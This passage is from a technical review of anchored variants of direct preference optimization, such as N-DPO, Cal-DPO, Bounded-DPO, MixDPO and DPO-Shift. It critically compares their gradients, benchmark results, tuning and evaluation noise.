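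The success of all four variants is a little suspicious. An absolute-value penalty with λ = 0.0002 pushes each log-probability with a constant weight of 0.0002. DPO's initial push is 250 times as strong at β = 0.1 and 25 times as strong at β = 0.01, so these variants should behave almost like DPO. The published pseudocode also swaps the two penalties, squaring the deviation in the branch labelled absolute-value and taking the absolute value in the branch labelled squared. The ten repeats seem to vary only the sampled answers, so they do not measure variation between training runs.

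The first version ends by reporting that raising the chosen response's probability did not always give the best model, and that the best results usually came with higher probability for some unseen answers. This counts against strong anchors of any kind. Shi and colleagues similarly found that a slight fall in the chosen response's probability can help chat models.

### N-DPO: the same idea per token

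*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* starts from the same penalty on the pair's total probability. In its example, three responses have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and a judge prefers the second to the first. DPO can lower the probabilities of both and so raise that of the third, which no judge saw. If the first two must keep their total of 0.7, the third stays at 0.3.

To stop length from distorting the penalty, N-DPO replaces each probability with $\bar\pi(y\mid x)=\pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$, the geometric mean probability of its tokens:

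$$L_{\text{N-DPO}}=\bar L_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2,$$

where $\bar L_{\text{DPO}}$ is the DPO loss computed from the same per-token averages. N-SimPO adds the penalty to SimPO.

Normalising by length makes the penalty usable but weakens the argument for it, because length-normalised probabilities do not sum to one over all responses. In the running example, the pair's normalised total starts at 0.74, although the model would almost never write either response. Holding that total constant does not limit how much probability unseen responses can gain.

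For small changes, the logarithm in the penalty is close to the average of the two per-token log-ratios, so N-DPO is roughly a per-token C2-DPO. The logarithm is 0.001 in state A and −0.099 in state B. With the settings used for Mistral (β = 1 and λ = 0.1), the penalty adds only 2% to the upward push on the chosen response in state B. It would add about 20% if the rejected response had lost one nat per token and the chosen response had lost nothing.

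The gradient shows which tokens the penalty acts on. Write $P$ for the pair's normalised total and $y^{(i)}$ for the i-th token of a response:

$$\nabla R = 2\lambda\log\frac{P}{P_{\text{ref}}}\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\frac{\bar\pi(y\mid x)}{P}\cdot\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_i\nabla\log\pi(y^{(i)}).$$

Every token's term has the same sign, so training raises the likelihood of every token in both responses if the total has fallen and lowers it if the total has risen. The paper argues that the least likely tokens dominate because the gradient of a log-probability contains the factor 1/π. This factor exaggerates the effect, as it does in Xiong and colleagues' argument. The gradient with respect to a token's own score is only twice as large at a probability of 0.0000001 as at 0.5, though it is 100 times as large as at 0.99.

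The inner sum is also the gradient of an ordinary likelihood term, so N-DPO's penalty acts as a likelihood term on both responses, with a weight that starts at zero and grows as the total falls. Any likelihood term would favour the improbable tokens in the same way.

### A few tokens account for most of the fall

After DPO training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the log-ratios of individual tokens mostly lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each response was typically around −10, meaning the token had become about 22,000 times less likely. If token changes followed a bell curve with that spread, the lowest of 200 tokens would usually be near −3 or −4. Under N-DPO, the lowest values moved much closer to zero, while the overall distribution hardly changed.

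Statistics for the two other models allow a rough estimate of the share of the total change that comes from these outliers. The paper appears to count a token as an outlier if it lost more than 2 nats, and to keep only the lowest 5% of tokens when more than 5% qualified. The last row multiplies the number of outliers by their average change and divides by the total change.

| | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, N-DPO | OLMo 7B, DPO | OLMo 7B, N-DPO |
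|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-ratio per token | −0.30 | −0.48 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| Outliers, share of tokens | 4.9% | 5.0% | 1.8% | 5.0% |
| Average log-ratio of outliers | −4.1 | −6.0 | −5.9 | −4.5 |
| Lowest log-ratio | −22.6 | −40.3 | −57.4 | −27.9 |
| Share of the net fall from outliers | 68% | 63% | 68% | 60% |

Under DPO, fewer than one token in twenty accounted for about two thirds of the fall in the log-probability of preferred responses. Summing over the whole response hides this, because a log-ratio of −10 could mean that every token of a 200-token answer became slightly less likely, or that one token became much less likely and the rest stayed the same. In the second case, the model would write the same answer up to that token and then continue differently.

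Whether the turn matters depends on which token it affects. More than a third of the outliers under DPO were punctuation, white space or common words such as "the", and on OLMo the most frequent outlier was the line break. A model loses nothing of value when it stops breaking a paragraph at a particular point, which supports the paper's explanation of why DPO improves answers while lowering the likelihood of the chosen ones. But displacement concentrated in a few tokens can still be harmful, because the token whose likelihood collapses may be the one that contains the answer.

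Developers can check whether the tokens with the lowest log-ratios in the chosen responses carry formatting or content. A few hundred responses should be enough, and the check takes little extra compute because DPO already computes the log-ratios.

### Where N-DPO reduced displacement

The paper plots the likelihood of whole responses during training only for Llama. The likelihood of the chosen responses fell under DPO and stayed about level under N-DPO. N-SimPO left the chosen responses about as likely as SimPO did but made the rejected ones much less likely, so the model separated the two more strongly.

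The penalty can't easily explain that second result, since a larger fall in the rejected response lowers the pair's total. The difference in settings probably explains it. The N-SimPO run used a target margin of 2.0 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, against 0.8 and $3\times10^{-7}$ for SimPO. The penalty may have made the more aggressive settings safe to use, but testing this would require a run of plain SimPO with the same settings.

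By contrast, the average token lost 1.6 times as much under N-DPO as under DPO on Mistral, and 2.4 times as much on OLMo. The outliers on Mistral were also more extreme. The paper does not specify whether these tokens come from chosen or rejected responses, so the figures may partly reflect stronger learning against the rejected ones. N-DPO also trained with about three times DPO's learning rate on all three models, which would increase every kind of drift.

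N-DPO nevertheless scored higher than DPO on every model. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the average change in points from the starting model on seven general benchmarks.

| | DPO | N-DPO | SimPO | N-SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, Mistral | 23.66 | 25.48 | 26.34 | 26.05 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama | 21.72 | 24.97 | 26.74 | 25.54 |
| AlpacaEval 2, OLMo | 8.96 | 9.88 | 5.15 | 8.70 |
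| General benchmarks, Mistral | −2.80 | −0.98 | −3.27 | −3.41 |
| General benchmarks, Llama | −3.25 | +3.04 | +1.14 | +3.69 |
| General benchmarks, OLMo | −1.58 | +0.72 | −0.73 | −4.81 |

The largest gain on general benchmarks came on Llama, the only model whose curves show less displacement. N-DPO also gained on Mistral and OLMo, where the average token's likelihood fell further, so less displacement explains at most part of the gains. The penalty helped SimPO in only two of the six comparisons.

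An ablation separates the effect of the penalty from that of length normalisation. Without the penalty (λ = 0), the AlpacaEval 2 scores were 20.21 for Mistral, 28.50 for Llama and 7.34 for OLMo. The penalty raised them to 22.10, 29.41 and 8.02, gains of 0.7 to 1.9 points. These N-DPO scores do not match the ones in the main comparison, where Llama scored 24.97, and the paper does not explain the difference. If the two sets are comparable at all, most of Llama's gain over DPO came from length normalisation and the new settings, with little from the penalty.

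## Comparisons on the same data

Most results so far compare one anchor with plain DPO. Three studies trained the same model on the same data with several anchors, and their results differ on which anchor is best and even on whether anchors beat plain DPO. Each study also introduced its own method, which ranked first in every comparison of anchors in its paper.

### Summaries, dialogue and film reviews

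Xiao and colleagues compared Cal-DPO with the other anchors on three tasks. For summaries and dialogue, they started with a supervised fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B and trained it on human preferences. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the starting model's and with the dataset's preferred answers, and the table gives the average of the two win rates. In the third task, GPT-2 Large continued film reviews, and a classifier scored how positive they were.

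| | Summaries (win rate, %) | Dialogue (win rate, %) | Film reviews (classifier score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 0.539 |
| DPO | 64.40 | 64.34 | 0.617 |
| DPO-Positive | 65.89 | 63.34 | 0.632 |
| DPO+NLL | 62.31 | 60.31 | 0.627 |
| Contrastive preference optimization | 66.01 | 67.86 | – |
| Cal-DPO | 67.49 | 69.07 | 0.645 |

DPO+NLL's win rate trailed plain DPO's by 2.1 points on summaries and 4.0 on dialogue. If each win rate came from 500 prompts, its sampling error would be about 2 points, so the first gap could easily be noise and the second is some evidence of a real difference.

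The likelihood term itself probably didn't cause the deficit, since contrastive preference optimization also adds a likelihood term to a DPO-style loss, and it beat DPO+NLL by 3.7 and 7.5 points. The two losses differ in their weights and in whether they use a reference model. Xiao and colleagues say they tuned the baselines thoroughly, but they don't list the weight on the likelihood term or DPO-Positive's λ, so an unsuitable weight could explain the deficit.

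The gains on film reviews are small. Xiao and colleagues define the score as the classifier's log-odds that a review is positive, so the starting model's 0.539 corresponds to a probability of 63%, DPO's 0.617 to 65% and Cal-DPO's 0.645 to 66%. Cal-DPO's reviews were also the most fluent, with a perplexity of 32.3 against 34.2 for DPO (lower is better).

### Instructions and maths with Qwen

Cho and colleagues used tests that a program can score. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the chosen responses. They then trained the models on UltraFeedback for the instruction-following test IFEval, and on UltraInteract, a set of about 220,000 reasoning examples, for GSM8K. The IFEval score is the average of four scores that count correct answers in different ways.

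| | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 23.03 | – | – |
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO+NLL | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO has the highest score in each column, by a small margin. On IFEval, it leads plain DPO by 1.9 points on the small model and 1.6 on the large one, both less than the sampling error of about 2.7 points on a difference between two scores. On GSM8K, it leads DPO by 2.5 points, about 1.4 standard errors.

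The tuning also favoured Bounded-DPO. For every method, Cho and colleagues kept the best combination of learning rate and number of epochs. But they fixed α at 1 for DPO+NLL and λ at 5 for DPO-Positive, while they tried seven values of Bounded-DPO's λ on IFEval with the small model. Bounded-DPO ranked first on that test only at λ = 0.5. At the other six values it scored 26.0 or less, below DPO-Positive's 26.46. Its ranking on GSM8K depends less on λ, since it scored at least 29.4 at every value they tried.

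The likelihood term also did poorly on GSM8K, where DPO+NLL scored half a point below DPO. The term should help most in this setting, with a weak model and problems that have one right answer. Iterative RPO gained 11.3 points on the same benchmark in a single round. The two experiments differ in almost everything else, including who wrote the solutions, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

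### Chat with Llama-3-8B

The comparison by Pang, Zhu and colleagues is the least favourable to anchors. They trained a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.73 | 10.19 |
| DPO | 9.37 | 16.77 |
| Cal-DPO | 4.56 | 7.45 |
| DPO+NLL | 4.25 | 8.45 |
| DPO-Positive | 4.53 | 4.04 |
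| DPO on the 90% of pairs that a CHES filter kept | 8.13 | 13.91 |
| DPO on the 50% of pairs that a CHES filter kept | 6.16 | 11.93 |
| MixDPO | 14.42 | 36.65 |

All three anchors scored about half as high as plain DPO and barely beat the starting model on the length-controlled measure. Each score has a standard error of about 1 point, which is too small to explain the gap to DPO for these particular models.

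This comparison is weaker evidence about the methods. The DPO model was a public checkpoint from the SimPO project, which had tuned its baselines. Pang, Zhu and colleagues trained the anchored models themselves and don't report α, λ or β for them. If they used α = 1 with the β = 0.01 of their own method, a likelihood term averaged over 200 tokens would start out as strong as DPO's push on the chosen response. In Iterative RPO, it starts out a tenth as strong as that push. The three anchors are quite different but scored within 0.3 points of one another, which also suggests a shared cause, such as an unsuitable learning rate.

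MixDPO, the paper's own method, sorts the pairs by how far apart an AI judge scored the two responses. It uses DPO on the pairs with large gaps, then switches to supervised training on the chosen responses from the pairs with small gaps. The paper also varies the cut-off between the two groups and tests supervised training on every chosen response without any DPO, which shows the effect of replacing more of the DPO with supervised training.

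| Share of pairs that got the supervised loss instead of DPO | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO, unsorted) | 9.37 | 16.77 |
| 12% | 14.42 | 36.65 |
| 31% | 6.48 | 25.47 |
| 50% | 3.80 | 2.61 |
| All | 0.27 | 1.74 |

Adding a little imitation improved results, but adding a lot made them much worse. Pang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback's chosen responses are poorly suited to supervised training because its makers built the dataset for preference learning. That would also explain the poor score of DPO+NLL, which applies the supervised loss to every pair.

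However, the 12% result is fragile. Swapping the closest tenth of the pairs with the next closest tenth lowered the length-controlled win rate from 14.42 to 8.72, slightly below plain DPO's. MixDPO's advantage on this model also did not extend to Arena-Hard, where it scored 16.6 against DPO's 20.4.

On GSM8K, the same training recipe gave results more like the earlier maths results. Starting from Mistral 7B, plain DPO lowered accuracy from 38.5% to 30.5%, while MixDPO ended at 38.5%. The scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of only 200 problems. The sampling error on the 8-point difference would then be nearly 5 points.

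### Filtering the pairs instead

A developer can also keep the loss unchanged and remove the pairs that cause displacement. Razin and colleagues compared this with adding a supervised term to the loss in their refusal experiments. The model wrote two responses to each unsafe prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it was the preferred response. Otherwise, a general reward model ranked the two.

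Plain DPO cut the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8% on the training prompts, much as it had for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. As the first section described, adding a supervised term prevented the drop, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores worked better. Training on up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again.

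The filter works here because pairs with two refusals, or with two non-refusals, tend to have high CHES scores and be removed. Razin and colleagues found that training on either type alone lowered the refusal rate. The remaining pairs mostly compare a refusal with a non-refusal, which teaches the model what the developer wants. A developer could probably get much of the benefit by dropping same-type pairs without computing CHES scores. DPO also worked without a filter on better data. Training on "gold" responses, which came from a range of models and which people had labelled, made the preferred responses more likely and did not reduce refusals.

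This advantage hasn't carried over to general chat. In Pang, Zhu and colleagues' table, DPO scored lower as the CHES filter removed more pairs. Computing the CHES scores took 50 minutes on eight H100 chips, while training took 40 minutes.

In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried a filter that needs less compute and drops pairs whose two responses are about equally likely under the reference model. DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was about the same with all the pairs (24.14%) as after filtering (23.89%).

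Few pairs in chat data are as uninformative as two refusals of the same request. Removing pairs with similar responses may therefore lose enough useful signal to roughly cancel the benefit of reduced displacement.

Chen and colleagues' own method, ComPO, uses the discarded pairs. It makes many small random changes to the model's output layer, records which ones make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the results into one update. Because it checks the two likelihoods separately, a change that lowers both does not count as a success, even if the margin grows. On one Llama-3 pair, the chosen log-probability rose from −46.761 to −46.728 and the rejected one fell from −47.410 to −47.520. These shifts are very small, but with 100 such pairs the DPO model's length-controlled win rate rose by about 3 points.

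### What a higher chosen likelihood costs

*DPO-Shift* measures the trade-off directly. The method multiplies the rejected response's reward by a factor $f$ below 1, and the analysis works out how one training step then differs from a DPO step. In the notation of the first section, and in units of $C$, the changes are

$$\text{chosen log-probability: } (1-f)\,\langle g_w,g_l\rangle, \qquad \text{gap between the log-ratios: } (1-f)\,\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big).$$

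When the inner product of the two gradients is positive, the chosen response's log-probability rises more, or falls less, than under DPO. Whenever the inner product is smaller than $\|g_l\|^2$, the gap between the two responses grows more slowly. In the toy pair, where the inner product is 5 and $\|g_l\|^2$ is 9, scaling the rejected response's gradient by 0.5 moves the chosen response's change from −1 to +1.5 and cuts the growth of the gap from 3 to 1.

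On UltraFeedback's test pairs, with a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, the inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs and the second quantity was negative for 81.7%. The published averages imply that, at the start of training, the gap is about 4 nats smaller for each nat the method restores to the chosen response, which is a large loss if the goal is to rank responses correctly.

As $f$ fell from 0.95 to 0.5, the chosen responses became more likely under the trained models, but the models ranked fewer held-out pairs correctly. They also scored lower on MT-Bench, which GPT-4o graded out of 10.

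| Factor $f$ | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.6 | 6.17 | 6.33 |
| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

A factor of 0.5 lowered Llama's score by 0.4 points and Qwen's by 0.7, well beyond the sampling error of about 0.2 on a difference. No fixed factor beat plain DPO on Qwen. The best of the paper's 16 settings, which included schedules that changed $f$ during training, raised the score by 0.23 on Llama and 0.17 on Qwen. Gains of that size are unsurprising when one picks the best of 16 noisy scores.

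With mild factors of 0.9 and 0.95, though, ranking accuracy stayed close to DPO's, while the chosen responses became clearly more likely. The perplexity of the held-out chosen responses was 4.5 at $f$ = 0.95 and 19.0 under DPO. These correspond to 1.50 and 2.94 nats per token, a difference of about 144 nats over a 100-token response.

A 5% change in one weight probably has such a large effect because nothing in the DPO loss counteracts even a weak downward drift in the likelihood of both responses. At $f$ = 0.95, the loss is 0.320 in state A and 0.334 in state B, so making both responses less likely slightly raises the loss. At $f$ = 1.05 the order reverses, with 0.307 in state A and 0.294 in state B, and the model can keep reducing its loss by making both responses less likely. When the developers tried 1.05, Llama soon produced unreadable text.

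The paper also reports that a judge model preferred DPO-Shift's answers to DPO's when $f$ was close to 1. The judge saw the dataset's reference answer and considered how close each answer was to it, so the test partly rewards DPO-Shift for doing what its loss trains it to do. ACPO's evaluation had the same problem.

### Home advantage and noise

The clearest pattern across the three multi-anchor studies is that a study's own method performs best. Anchors do much worse in tests run by other groups. Cal-DPO beat every rival in tests by Xiao and colleagues, who proposed it, but scored half as much as plain DPO in tests by Pang, Zhu and colleagues. In Li's GSM8K test, which compared only anchors proposed by others, Cal-DPO's gain over DPO was not statistically significant.

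The comparison between DPO-Positive and DPO+NLL is fairer, because none of these three papers promotes either anchor. DPO-Positive scored higher in six of the seven tests above, counting the length-controlled score for AlpacaEval 2. Most of the gaps are within the noise and several tests share training data, so this is weak evidence in favour of DPO-Positive. Its higher scores may also just reflect the settings, because a badly chosen weight probably does less harm with DPO-Positive, whose penalty switches off once the preferred response reaches its likelihood under the reference model, than with DPO+NLL, whose extra term always applies.

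Few of these papers report how much a score varies between runs, but Chen and colleagues do. They ran ComPO five times with the same settings on Mistral 7B, and the length-controlled win rate averaged 25.9% with a standard deviation of about 1 point. Their comparison with DPO uses the best run, which scored 27.1%. With the average, the gain over the DPO model they started from is 2 points instead of 3.3. Several of the differences between anchors are no larger than the 1.2-point gap between the best run and the average.

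The judges are a second source of error, because judge models often score longer answers higher, and Xiao and colleagues note that DPO tends to produce them. Chen and colleagues suspect this effect in their own results. On Mistral 7B, DPO's answers averaged 513 tokens against 468 for their method, and DPO won on Arena-Hard, which does not correct for length, but lost on the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. The win rates for summaries and dialogue also have no length correction, so they may understate the performance of an anchor that keeps answers short. Length bias can't explain the poor results on Llama-3-8B, where the anchors lost on both measures.

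All the models in these comparisons are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Llama-2-70B-Chat, which Iterative RPO used, is the only large model with a published test of the likelihood term, and nobody has published a comparison of the other anchors on it.

### Does the likelihood term help most on hard tasks with weak models?

The likelihood term is the only anchor that has been tested enough to look for a pattern. If displacement is harmful where few answers are correct, the term should help most there, and it should help weak models more because they have more to learn from correct solutions. The table shows the change, in percentage points, from adding the term to plain DPO.

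| Study | Tasks | Starting model | Who wrote the responses | Weight α | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative RPO | GSM8K, MATH, ARC-Challenge | Llama-2-70B-Chat | Mostly the model | 1, per token | +11.3, +5.3, +2.0 |
| Xiong and colleagues | GSM8K, MATH | Gemma 7B, 100 supervised steps | The model | Not given | +3.2, +2.2 |
| Xiong and colleagues | GSM8K, MATH | Gemma 7B, three supervised epochs | The model | Not given | −2.2, −1.7 |
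| Liu and colleagues | GSM8K, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, MBPP | Gemma 7B | Others | 0.2, per token | +4.6, +3.4, −0.2, 0.0 |
| Cho and colleagues | GSM8K | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Others | 1 | −0.5 |
| Cho and colleagues | IFEval | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 7B | Others | 1 | +0.7, +0.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B | Others | 0.005 | +2.1, +0.2 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Summaries, dialogue | Pythia-2.8B | Others | Not given | −2.1, −4.0 |
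| Pang, Zhu and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Llama-3-8B | Others | Not given | −5.1 |

The first half of the pattern holds loosely. Every gain above 2.1 points is on a maths or science test with definite answers, and the two losses on dialogue and chat are among the three largest. The SimPO result mentioned with the maths agent shows the same split. But in every study where the model wrote its own responses, the task was maths or science, so the table can't separate the effect of the task type from the effect of the source of the responses.

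There is less evidence that the term helps weaker models more. Only Xiong and colleagues' two rows vary the strength of a single model, and they fit this pattern, although the number of training rounds also changed. The pattern does not hold across studies. The term did not help Cho and colleagues' Qwen 0.5B, by far the smallest model with a GSM8K score in the table, while the 70B model gained the most.

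How well the chosen responses work as supervised training data may be a better guide to how much the likelihood term helps. In the Iterative RPO experiments, supervised training alone beat plain DPO by 3.4 points on GSM8K and 4.4 on MATH, and the likelihood term brought its two largest gains on those benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, supervised training trailed DPO by 3.0 points, and the term added 2.0. On IFEval with the small Qwen model, supervised training trailed by 2.2 points, and the term added 0.7. On AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3-8B, supervised training trailed by 9.1 points, and the term lowered the score by 5.1.

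These are only five results, and in the Qwen experiment the supervised model was also DPO's starting point, so its deficit is hard to compare with the others. The link is still plausible, because the term is itself supervised training on those responses.
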